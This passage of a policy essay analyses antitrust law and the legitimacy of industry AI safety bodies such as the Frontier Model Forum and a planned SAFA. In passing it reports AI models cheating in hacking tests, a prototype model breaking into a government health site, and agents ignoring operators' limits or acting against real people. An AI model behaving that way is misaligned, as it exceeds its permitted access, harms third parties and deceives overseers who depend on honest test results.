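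In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), established firms blocked a rival's product through a standards body's vote rather than by refusing the rival membership. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve its product. Steel producers feared the competition and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel producers argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which competition law generally permits. The Supreme Court held that firms with an economic interest do not have this protection when they exercise decision-making power in a private standards body. It added that private standards can have great benefits when a body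 bases them on expert judgement and its procedures prevent biased members from controlling the result.

To win easily, a refused developer today would need to show that competitors had acted together to keep it out and that they had market power or controlled something essential. If it could not show market power or control of something essential, it would have to prove under the rule of reason that the refusal harmed competition and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. Proving that it had lost some business would not be enough, because the law protects competition rather than individual competitors. The body would defend itself by showing that its rule served a legitimate purpose and that it applied the rule consistently. The law does not always require a hearing or written reasons, but providing them makes that defence much easier.

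The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government in advance risks paying only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The act covers organisations whose procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, consensus and appeals. A version of SAFA in which three laboratories wrote the standards and nobody could appeal would probably not qualify.

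SAFA would also lack FINRA's statutory backing, so if it excluded a competitor, it could not claim that the law had given it the job of policing the industry. The stock exchange could make that claim and still lost to Silver. SAFA could reduce this legal risk by letting people with no stake in the laboratories decide whom to admit. The possible leaders 李 lists include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, but the report does not say whether a chair or chief executive would decide who could join.

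### The European guidelines

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how this prohibition applies to standards. Their definition of a standard includes the conditions for obtaining a quality mark, so they would probably cover a safety certificate for AI models.

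An agreement on standards normally complies with competition law if participation is unrestricted, the procedure for adopting the standard is transparent, nobody is obliged to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an agreement failed one of these conditions, the Commission would assess its actual or likely effects on competition, because the failure alone does not make it unlawful. If the Commission found harm, the members could still try to show that the agreement had benefits that consumers shared, that the restriction was indispensable to those benefits and that enough competition remained.

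The Forum would fail the first condition if it used its present membership criteria for setting standards. In the 2023 guidelines, however, the Commission recognises situations in which restricting participation may do no harm:

- several standards or standards organisations compete with each other;
- the participants could not have agreed on a standard, or would have been unlikely to, without limiting their number;
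- the restriction is temporary and helps the work to advance quickly, and all competitors have a chance to take part at the major milestones.

The last situation might suit SAFA. Three laboratories could write a first draft on their own and then invite Meta, Mistral, Cohere and others to revise it before adoption. Their argument would be weaker if they adopted the standard before inviting comments. The Commission also warns that giving certain bodies the exclusive right to test products against a standard can itself restrict competition. SAFA plans to certify independent auditors, so letting any competent auditor qualify would be legally safer.

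A developer that the Forum refused can weaken its own legal case by helping to create a successful parallel body, because the Forum can cite that body as evidence of competition between standards organisations. In the United States, too, a credible alternative makes it harder to show that the first body controls something essential. *Associated Press* limits this defence, since AP lost even though other news agencies existed, but the established body's lawyers will probably still raise it if the developer sues.

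### A refused certificate

In a hypothetical case, five leading laboratories run a safety body. Only members can get its certificate, and most banks and hospitals will buy only certified models. A sixth developer passes the body's published tests and applies to join. The five laboratories vote to refuse it, give no reasons and provide no appeal.

The developer would have a strong case in an American court. It could argue that the certificate had become essential for selling to banks and hospitals, which is close to the test in *Northwest*. The laboratories that voted were its competitors, and because the developer had passed their tests, the body would struggle to give a safety reason for refusing it. An internal email complaining about the applicant's low prices would make the body's position much worse, because *Associated Press* prohibits a body from rejecting an applicant for being a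 competitor.

The body's best argument would be that it had not made the certificate essential. In *Radiant Burners* the gas companies had allegedly agreed to withhold gas, whereas the banks and hospitals here decided for themselves what to buy. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). The institute had delayed certifying a new type of rod for oil wells, but buyers could still use uncertified rods, so the court did not treat the delay as a boycott. The AI developer would need evidence that members had pressed customers to insist on the certificate, or that customers had no practical way to judge safety without it. The lack of another way to judge safety seems plausible for a small hospital, but less so for a large bank with its own technical staff.

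The reason for refusal could also reverse the outcome. If the developer had failed a test that the body applied equally to its own members, it would probably lose, even if the result ruined its business. A certificate is useful to buyers because some products do not get it. The case would be closer if every member had passed the test but only closed developers were able to pass it, for example because it required the ability to withdraw a model after release. The court would have to decide whether that requirement was necessary for safety or whether another safeguard would have worked as well.

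In the European Union, the developer could argue that the body restricted participation and denied access to a quality mark on fair terms. The laboratories would have to show why they could not certify non-members, which would be difficult because they can test a model without letting its developer see confidential warnings or vote on the rules. A court or the Commission could therefore open the certificate to everyone without changing the membership. This might be better for the developer than membership, since it would get access to customers without paying three years of fees.

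### A refused seat at a discussion forum

Now suppose the body issues no certificate. Its members meet four times a year to discuss research and publish guidance that anybody can use. They refuse the same developer, again without giving reasons.

The developer would probably lose in both the United States and the European Union, because it can still sell its models, read the guidance and arrange discussions with other laboratories. Northwest's expulsion of Pacific did more measurable damage, since it cost Pacific a share of profits, and even that was not illegal per se. The refusal may be petty, but courts do not generally supervise who is invited to professional meetings. In Europe, the developer would have a weak claim under Article 101 unless the published guidance became a standard that customers or regulators expected it to follow.

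The actual Frontier Model Forum is more like this forum than like the body that issues certificates, but its confidential channel makes the comparison less certain. A refused developer might argue that without warnings about new attacks, it could not keep its models safe and therefore could not compete. It would have to prove that it could not find enough of these attacks itself or learn about them elsewhere. The channel somewhat resembles AP, whose members also pooled information that each had gathered separately. A court would probably give the Forum more room to choose its members, because careless handling of a jailbreak can harm every member's users, whereas printing AP's stories does not put other members' readers at such risk. If the Forum goes ahead with its plan to share some warnings with non-members, the developer's argument will weaken further.

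A discussion forum carries a different legal risk, because rivals that meet regularly could agree on prices or release dates. The developer they kept out might then be the only one still competing. Most trade associations have a lawyer present at meetings for this reason. A written agenda and minutes would help the members of an AI safety body show that they had discussed jailbreaks rather than prices.

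### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Laboratories that cooperate through a body like SAFA could face the same statutes even if they let everyone in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier laboratories coordinate on safety standards, according to the *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary from the London law firm Fladgate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to protect the leaders from competition. OpenAI does not think a waiver is needed, and Business Today reported that month that the companies planning SAFA disagreed about this.

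OpenAI is probably right about most of what safety bodies do now. Laboratories can exchange jailbreaks to help each other repair their products without revealing prices or plans. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and jailbreaks are similar enough for the same reasoning to apply. A voluntary testing standard would also usually survive the rule of reason if the laboratories followed a fair procedure. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already negotiating a binding agreement to probe each other's commercial models for weaknesses, with each promising not to keep the other's data. This suggests that neither company expects such cooperation to be illegal without a waiver.

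Amodei has a better case if the laboratories want to agree on how fast they develop AI. His essay called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, and an agreement between competitors to delay better products resembles an agreement to produce less. Good intentions would not necessarily make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. Laboratories could try to distinguish a pause for a specific safety test from a general slowdown, but a court might not accept the distinction.

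Ferguson could not remove this uncertainty even if he changed his mind. An agency can announce that it does not intend to sue, but developers and customers can still sue for triple damages. Only Congress could give the laboratories reliable protection, and it would have to decide which agreements to protect.

His suspicion is reasonable where it concerns rules that would cost newcomers more than established firms, which is also AI Central's worry about the White House accord. But competition law offers little help against lobbying, because the doctrine that the steel producers invoked in *Allied Tube* lets companies ask Congress for a law that would hurt their competitors. A waiver would not change that, but it could protect decisions the laboratories made among themselves, including refusals to admit a competitor, which *Allied Tube* currently leaves open to challenge.

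On 30 September the FTC disclosed that it had been conducting a separate investigation of AI companies for weeks. According to AI Central, the investigation concerns how the companies disclosed incidents and contained their agents, so it is not evidence that the agency considers their cooperation illegal.

Congress could address part of both men's concerns by writing a waiver that covered only named activities, such as a temporary pause while an independent evaluator tested a dangerous capability. It could require the laboratories to report each agreement to the FTC and let the protection expire unless Congress renewed it. It could also exclude decisions about membership and certificates from the waiver, so that a developer the laboratories shut out could still sue.

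## What makes a parallel body legitimate

A safety body can comply with competition law and still have a weak claim to write rules for other companies. The strength of that claim depends on the body's legitimacy, which has two senses. A body is legitimate in fact if the people affected accept its right to set rules, which an observer could measure with a survey or by counting the companies that comply. It is legitimate in the second sense, justified, if those people have good reason to accept that right. Companies might accept a body with famous members even though those members wrote its rules in secret and in their own favour, or ignore a fair and careful body because they have never heard of it.

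Public acceptance does sometimes change when the reasons for it change. In November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies and called social licence, meaning public acceptance, "absolutely critical". According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), a prototype OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics site in June. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. This gave Australians a good reason to trust voluntary reporting less.

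### Why people accept a body

The sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of acceptance in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). *Pragmatic* legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a developer supports the Frontier Model Forum because it receives useful warnings about jailbreaks. *Moral* legitimacy comes from a belief that a body does the right thing, judged by its results, procedures, structure or leaders. *Cognitive* legitimacy comes from familiarity. People understand what the body is for and can hardly imagine an alternative, so they stop asking who gave it authority. Few web developers, for instance, ask why WHATWG decides what counts as HTML.

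Suchman thought cognitive legitimacy was the hardest kind to obtain and the most lasting. A new parallel body has almost none, so its founders usually start by offering benefits. A jump in membership is therefore good evidence that companies expect to benefit, but not that they consider the body fair. The benefits can also put off outsiders. For example, a promise to keep members' failures confidential might attract companies but give the public a reason for suspicion.

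### What would justify acceptance

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which comes from letting affected people take part, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedures in between, including whether they are open and whether officials answer for their decisions.

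Good results can partly make up for limited participation. Most people are content for a few engineers to set safety limits for bridges because they can see that bridges rarely fall. An AI safety body can't rely on results so easily, because its greatest success would be preventing a disaster, which is hard to verify. If nobody uses a model to make a pathogen next year, the Forum's thresholds may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Participation and procedure therefore matter more for an AI body than for a bridge committee.

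The philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who later co-wrote the work on contested multilateralism, proposed a more exact standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They had in mind institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They thought the consent of governments was too weak a test by itself, since many governments do not represent their people, and that worldwide democracy was too demanding. Their standard requires the continuing consent of democratic governments and adds three conditions:

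- Minimal moral acceptability. The institution must not persistently violate basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit. It must provide benefits that people could not get without it, and its claim weakens if a clearly better alternative is available at a reasonable cost.
- Institutional integrity. Its conduct must not differ grossly from its own stated procedures and goals.

People will disagree about whether an institution meets these conditions, so it must also give outsiders reliable information and let them challenge its performance and goals.

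Judged by comparative benefit, a parallel body's claim to legitimacy can weaken even if its work gets no worse. If the Forum shared warnings competently among six companies and a new body offered to do the same for sixty without more leaks, the Forum's claim would weaken. A new body that only repeated the Forum's work to give its founders more status would have hardly any claim of its own.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that claim a right to rule, which means making rules and penalizing those who break them. The Forum mostly publishes advice, which developers can ignore. SAFA would certify auditors and define which models need assessment, so it would have more to justify.

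Extending these theories to associations of companies suggests five questions:

1. Whom does the body represent?
2. Who can object to a decision, and does anybody have to answer?
3. Do its members and leaders disclose their conflicts of interest?
4. Can outsiders check its claims?
5. Does its work succeed?

### The WTO's principles for international standards

Trade law offers a second check. If a government bases a technical regulation on a relevant international standard, WTO rules presume that the regulation does not restrict trade unnecessarily. Governments therefore care which standards count as international. In November 2000 the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing them:

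- Transparency. The body publishes its work programme, drafts and results, and leaves time for written comments.
- Openness. Relevant organisations from every WTO member can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus. The process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance. Standards meet the needs of regulators and markets without distorting competition or holding back innovation.
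- Coherence. The body avoids duplicating the work of other international standards bodies.
- Development. The body takes account of the obstacles that keep developing countries from participating.

Restricting membership can prevent an organisation from being treated as an international standards body. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to treat the organisation behind a dolphin protection agreement as one, because a new country could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite it. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality but could not prove it. If SAFA admitted members only by invitation, a government that relied on its standards could face a similar objection. The comparison is imperfect because the openness principle mainly concerns national standards organisations and the dispute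 concerned countries, whereas SAFA's members would be companies.

Every parallel body loses some legitimacy on grounds of coherence, because by definition it overlaps with another body. The two bodies could reduce the problem by dividing up the work or recognising each other's tests.

### Four bodies compared

The table applies the five questions to the Forum, SAFA, the Open Secure AI Alliance and China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include companies. "Not known" means no public document or report answers the question.

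| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA (planned) | Open Secure AI Alliance | AIIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Six large American companies | Three laboratories are planning it; membership undecided | More than 120 organisations in August 2026, mostly companies | Companies and universities, with guidance from a ministry |
| Objections | Members can object through the board; no known procedure for others | Not announced | Anyone could comment on the SAFE draft; no known duty to reply | Not known |
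| Conflicts of interest | Names its members and board; no known rule on stepping aside | Not announced | Names its members; choice of SAFE's reviewers unsettled | Not known |
| Outside checks | Publishes shared methods | Plans to certify independent auditors | Publishes tools that anyone can test | Publishes commitments; companies make their own disclosures |
| Results | Members use the channel; its effect is not known | None yet | Tools available; no known SAFE report | Effect not known |

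The Forum's planned advisory board raises a question of institutional integrity. When the Forum launched in 2023, its founders promised in *Our purpose* to set up the board within months, with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum still described the plan in 2024, but the governance passage on its current mission page omits it, and the board is not publicly known to have met. One abandoned plan is far from the gross mismatch that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind, but the Forum could at least explain what happened to it.

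Outsiders can read the testing methods the Frontier Model Forum publishes but can't tell which developers follow them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, for example, explains how developers test for dangerous capabilities, but the Forum presents it as a view of the whole field rather than of any one organisation. A biologist could use it to criticise a common type of test, but would need Amazon's own publications or an independent audit to find out whether Amazon runs that test.

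SAFA's possible leaders show why disclosure matters even when everybody is well qualified. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI testing center. If appointed, Barnes would have an interest in SAFA's decision if METR applied to become a certified auditor, and Christiano would have one in decisions about OpenAI. Almost anybody with comparable expertise has similar ties, so it would be more practical for SAFA to publish them and make advisers step aside from decisions those ties affect than to look for experts without any.

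Of the four bodies, the Open Secure AI Alliance has the best-documented openness, since it published its draft of SAFE for public comment. The AIIA has the closest documented link to a government, through the ministry that guides it. This link may make the AIIA more answerable to the state, but it does not satisfy Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of democratic consent, and the public has no known way to challenge the AIIA's decisions.

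None of the four has documented procedures that would satisfy all of the WTO committee's principles. The Open Secure AI Alliance comes closest on transparency. The Forum's entry conditions conflict with the principle of openness, and SAFA would have trouble meeting the principle of impartiality if three American suppliers alone adopted its first standards. The principles matter less for the AIIA, which is a national association. None of the four is known to have a programme for helping organisations from developing countries take part in its decisions.

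### Whether openness makes outsiders' bodies more legitimate

Defenders of bodies formed by outsiders can argue that people have more reason to accept rules they helped to write. By that reasoning, the Open Secure AI Alliance should have a better claim to legitimacy than the Forum, because it has far more members. Cohere's Aidan Gomez relies on a similar idea when he asks, according to The Straits Times, whose interests the rules protect.

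But a hundred companies can represent one interest. Suppose 100 of the alliance's 120 members build or sell products that use open-weight models. They might vote heavily against restricting a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Adding another hundred similar companies would only increase that majority, and the people who would catch the disease still would not have a vote. Open membership can even make it easier for one interest to take over, as the steel producers did in *Allied Tube*.

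The alliance's supporters could reply that its members have more varied interests than this suggests. A bank that runs AI agents loses money if they misbehave, so it may want stricter safeguards than the company that sold them. Security researchers build their reputations by finding flaws in members' tools. The Forum doesn't represent the public either, and its six members also compete in similar markets, so the alliance being an industry body is no reason to prefer the Forum.

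The reply supports a limited version of the argument. The alliance's wider membership gives it a better claim than the Forum to write rules for securing AI agents, because many of its members build, use or protect such agents. It has no special claim to decide whether developers should publish models with dangerous biological abilities, a decision that would affect people far beyond the industry. A body that wanted to make that decision would need to give those people a share of the votes, much as the Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental and social groups equal standing with businesses. The alliance could instead leave the decision to a government.

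### Whether only the leading laboratories know enough

Frontier laboratories can claim authority on the grounds of access and expertise. They see their models months before most other people, can examine the training records, and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Somebody without this knowledge might ban a harmless technique or overlook a dangerous one. For a related reason, Hassabis wanted industry to pay most of a standards body's costs. He thought the body would need substantial funding to attract world-class technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests.

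One objection is that the laboratories would be regulating themselves, and some critics in 2026 expected them to be too lenient. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) cites critics who compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

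Other critics feared that rules would be too demanding for smaller companies. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plans "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, while companies making small custom models could not. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument about start-ups.

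Both kinds of critic could be right about the same rule. An annual audit costing $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a laboratory that earns $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. If the audit also missed most dangers, it would protect the large laboratory from competition and do little for the public.

The laboratories reply that they are asking governments to impose binding rules on them. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. He wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Anthropic had also delayed work on its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence that it will accept a disadvantage. The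 Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) anticipated this reply, arguing that the industry welcomes regulation as long as it writes the rules itself.

Amodei's reply answers the charge of leniency better than it answers Sacks's, because a law can burden a start-up just as much as a private rule can. Congress could exempt small companies, but that has a drawback. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain.

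The claim about knowledge is also weaker than it sounds. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it has found a way to generate jailbreaks automatically against the best-defended systems, and that it has caught models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. State evaluators can also use national security information that companies may not have. The institute does make mistakes, and in one of its tests agents acted against real people and organisations. Even so, its work is strong evidence that a body outside the laboratories can understand frontier models well enough to examine them.

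Outside evaluators often lack access to models. Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. The institute said in September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If a company could share its superior knowledge of its model by granting access, that knowledge is a poor argument for letting the company write the rules.

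A government can also take the laboratories' advice without letting them decide. Three American agencies wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents ignore their operators' limits. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a consortium commented on the document, but the agencies issued it. Fladgate reports that Musk suggested having rival laboratories test each other's models before release. Rivals have the knowledge and a motive to find faults, but they may also exaggerate them or agree to be lenient with each other.

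Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, which is a weaker safeguard. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this as more flexible than government licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them in public. That would give self-regulation some force, but only over what the companies promised. Even then, a regulator would have trouble proving that a company lacked "robust internal controls", because the accord does not define them precisely.

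Choosing an auditor also gives the company some influence over it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The magazine also alleges that METR receives money from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Readers of an evaluation should know about both ties, though neither would prove that the evaluation was biased.

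People inside the laboratory must be free to talk to evaluators too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to embedding external assessors. Without an independent account, it would be unfair to assume either side is right. Published rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would make such disputes easier to settle.

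I think the laboratories' knowledge gives them a strong claim to be consulted but little claim to the final say. Engineers at three companies might safely write a technical rule about isolating a test environment if anybody could inspect their reasoning. But those companies should not decide alone which of their competitors need a certificate.

### What recognition by a government adds

Government recognition can mean anything from a friendly statement to legal power. In the White House accord, President Trump praised companies' self-regulation without creating a supervisor for it. FINRA, the brokers' organisation that inspired SAFA, has much fuller recognition, including compulsory membership and a federal supervisor that can review its decisions.

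Full recognition of this kind makes the rules binding on companies that never agreed to them, which voluntary bodies cannot do. It can also make the body more legitimate, because a refused company can appeal to somebody its competitors do not employ, and voters can replace the politicians responsible for the supervisor. But a legal mandate would not make SAFA's tests accurate or remove its advisers' conflicts of interest, and a government might recognise a body because its members lobbied effectively.

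Recognition could come indirectly through state laws. Tam writes in *United States* that Illinois will introduce annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. If Illinois accepted only auditors that SAFA had certified, every company covered by the law would have to use one, including those that had not helped write SAFA's standards. Illinois is not known to plan this, but if it did, it would have good reason to insist first on published criteria, disclosure of interests and a right of appeal. Accepting auditors certified by a second body would give companies an alternative to SAFA, but some would probably choose whichever auditor was more lenient.

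## Whether a second body raises or lowers safety standards

A developer that can choose between two safety bodies may prefer the more lenient one, but its customers may trust only the stricter one. People who expect a second body to lower standards can argue as follows:

1. Developers can choose which body to join, and strict rules cost them time and money.
2. A body needs members for their fees and for the authority they lend it.
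3. Customers and regulators treat both bodies' approval as equally good.
4. Each body can therefore attract members by relaxing its rules, and its rival has to follow or lose them.

People who expect standards to rise can start from what the approval is worth:

1. A developer gains from a body's approval only if customers or regulators think it means something.
2. Customers and regulators can tell a strict body from a lax one.
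3. They prefer models that the strict body has approved, because a failure would cost them something.
4. A body can therefore attract careful developers by tightening its rules, and approval from a lax rival loses its value.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions about whether outsiders can tell strict standards from lax ones. Both also depend on who is harmed when a model fails, so the answers may differ from one danger to another. A bank that runs AI agents has money at stake and can hire people to compare the two bodies' tests. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer, and its customers may have had no reason to ask how carefully it tested for this. A second body is therefore more likely to raise standards for securing agents than for preventing biological misuse, unless the law makes developers pay for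 the harm. A legal minimum would also help, because the bodies could not compete by setting standards below it.

### Choosing a certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) uses a three-stage model to analyse how the owner of a product or idea chooses somebody to vouch for it.

1. The owner picks a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise more with owners, and others care more about quality for users.
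2. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it. It may also demand changes, such as a lower price.
3. Users decide whether to buy, knowing how friendly the certifier is to owners.

A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users or persuades them to pay more.

An invented example shows why a weaker applicant may need a stricter certifier. Suppose a hospital is considering two AI models. Safety aside, a famous developer's model falls 2 points short of being worth its price, and a newcomer's falls 7 points short. Each model's safety is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to +10 points to the hospital, which cannot measure it. A certifier can measure it and endorses every model whose safety reaches a pass mark, *t*. The models that pass have an average safety of (*t* + 10)/2.

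The famous developer needs a certificate that implies an average of at least 2. A pass mark of −6 is enough, and its model has an 80% chance of reaching that. The newcomer needs an average of 7, which requires a pass mark of 4, and its model has only a 30% chance of passing. It would be more likely to pass the lenient certifier's test, but the hospital would still refuse to buy. If the newcomer cut its price by 3 points, a pass mark of −2 would be enough, and its chance of passing would rise to 60%.

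Lerner and Tirole derive the same pattern in general, and Chiao and colleagues found it among real standards organisations.

The model's result depends on the hospital knowing how strict each certifier is. Suppose it instead believed that the lenient certifier used the strict pass mark of 4. The newcomer would then have an 80% chance of getting the lenient certificate and making the sale, and the hospital would lose an average of 5 points per purchase. The strict certificate would be harder to get but no more persuasive to the hospital, so the strict certifier would have to relax its rules or lose its applicants.

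Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation reduces social welfare for attractive ones. These conclusions are hard to apply to biological misuse because their model includes only the interests of owners and users.

A developer that fails one body's test can try the other's. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes sellers moving down a pecking order of certifiers in this way. It explains that certifiers may keep rejected applicants' names secret partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Secrecy also makes a lower-tier certificate look worse, since buyers suspect that its holder failed elsewhere, and this gives the top certifier more market power. An AI body that published its refusals would make forum shopping easier to detect, but it might deter developers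 that were unsure of passing.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but set no amount. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

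*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 of the programme's member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production.

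Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in dirtier parts of the industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. In a separate comparison of total emissions, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. This may be because the programme drew campaigners' and regulators' attention to the firms outside it.

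King and Lenox call one of the dangers a "smoke screen". When every firm displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters, and a firm can cite the badge after an accident as proof that it was careful. The hospital's problem is similar, except that here the customer can't tell two members of the same body apart.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members did improve.

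This study of Responsible Care shows that a voluntary programme can attract poor performers when nobody outside checks their work. Any AI body that accepts members' own descriptions of their safety tests may face the same risk. The study cannot show whether a second body would have helped, because Responsible Care had no rival in it. Repeating the study for AI would be difficult because no law requires an annual count of each laboratory's unsafe behaviour. King and Lenox thought such research would be almost impossible in many industries.

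King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that researchers credit with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also had fewer companies to watch than the chemical programme did, and they competed less with each other. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". As planned, SAFA would have auditors but no government regulator to back them.

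The chemical association later changed the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, who defended the programme, replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report and credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He has an interest in that account, but public criticism plausibly did more than the association's own "velvet glove".

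### Who joins, and who can be expelled

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that heavier polluters tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

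Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion caused the difference. They came from different industries, and a programme that expels members may be stricter in other ways too. Lenox and Nash offered this explanation as speculation. Still, it makes sense that a careless firm would avoid a body that might publicly expel it.

If the same applies to AI, a second body could weaken the first one's threat of expulsion. A developer that the Forum expelled could join a rival and tell customers that it still belonged to a safety organisation. The rival could prevent this by asking applicants whether another body had expelled them and checking their answers. Unlike Responsible Care, the Forum screens companies before they join. This should keep out some careless companies, but it does little about members that become careless later.

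Staying out of a safety body is poor evidence that a firm is careless. Lenox describes "loners", firms that behave responsibly but don't join because they have their own system or think membership would hurt their reputation. An AI developer with unusually strict tests might also stay out of both bodies.

### Rival forest certificates

Forestry provides better evidence about competition because two bodies certify the same kind of land. In the United States, the forest industry's national association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as an alternative to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) that was friendlier to industry, much as European landowners founded PEFC. Together, SFI and FSC cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

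In a 2010 case study, Christine Overdevest argued that competition between certification schemes had raised forestry standards. In her account, public comparisons embarrassed the industry-backed schemes, which tightened their rules to look more credible. But a case study can't show what the industry would have done if the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme had been the only one.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, measured the changes more systematically. They thought earlier researchers disagreed partly because they defined strictness differently. A scheme can be stricter by covering more issues, imposing more mandatory requirements on each, or setting a higher level that landowners must reach. They compared the FSC's American standard with the SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

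Neither scheme significantly changed the range of issues it covered. Both added mandatory requirements, but the FSC added more, so the gap between them grew. The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of the SFI's might have benefited firms. On indigenous peoples' rights, for example, the FSC required free, prior and informed consent, whereas the SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights.

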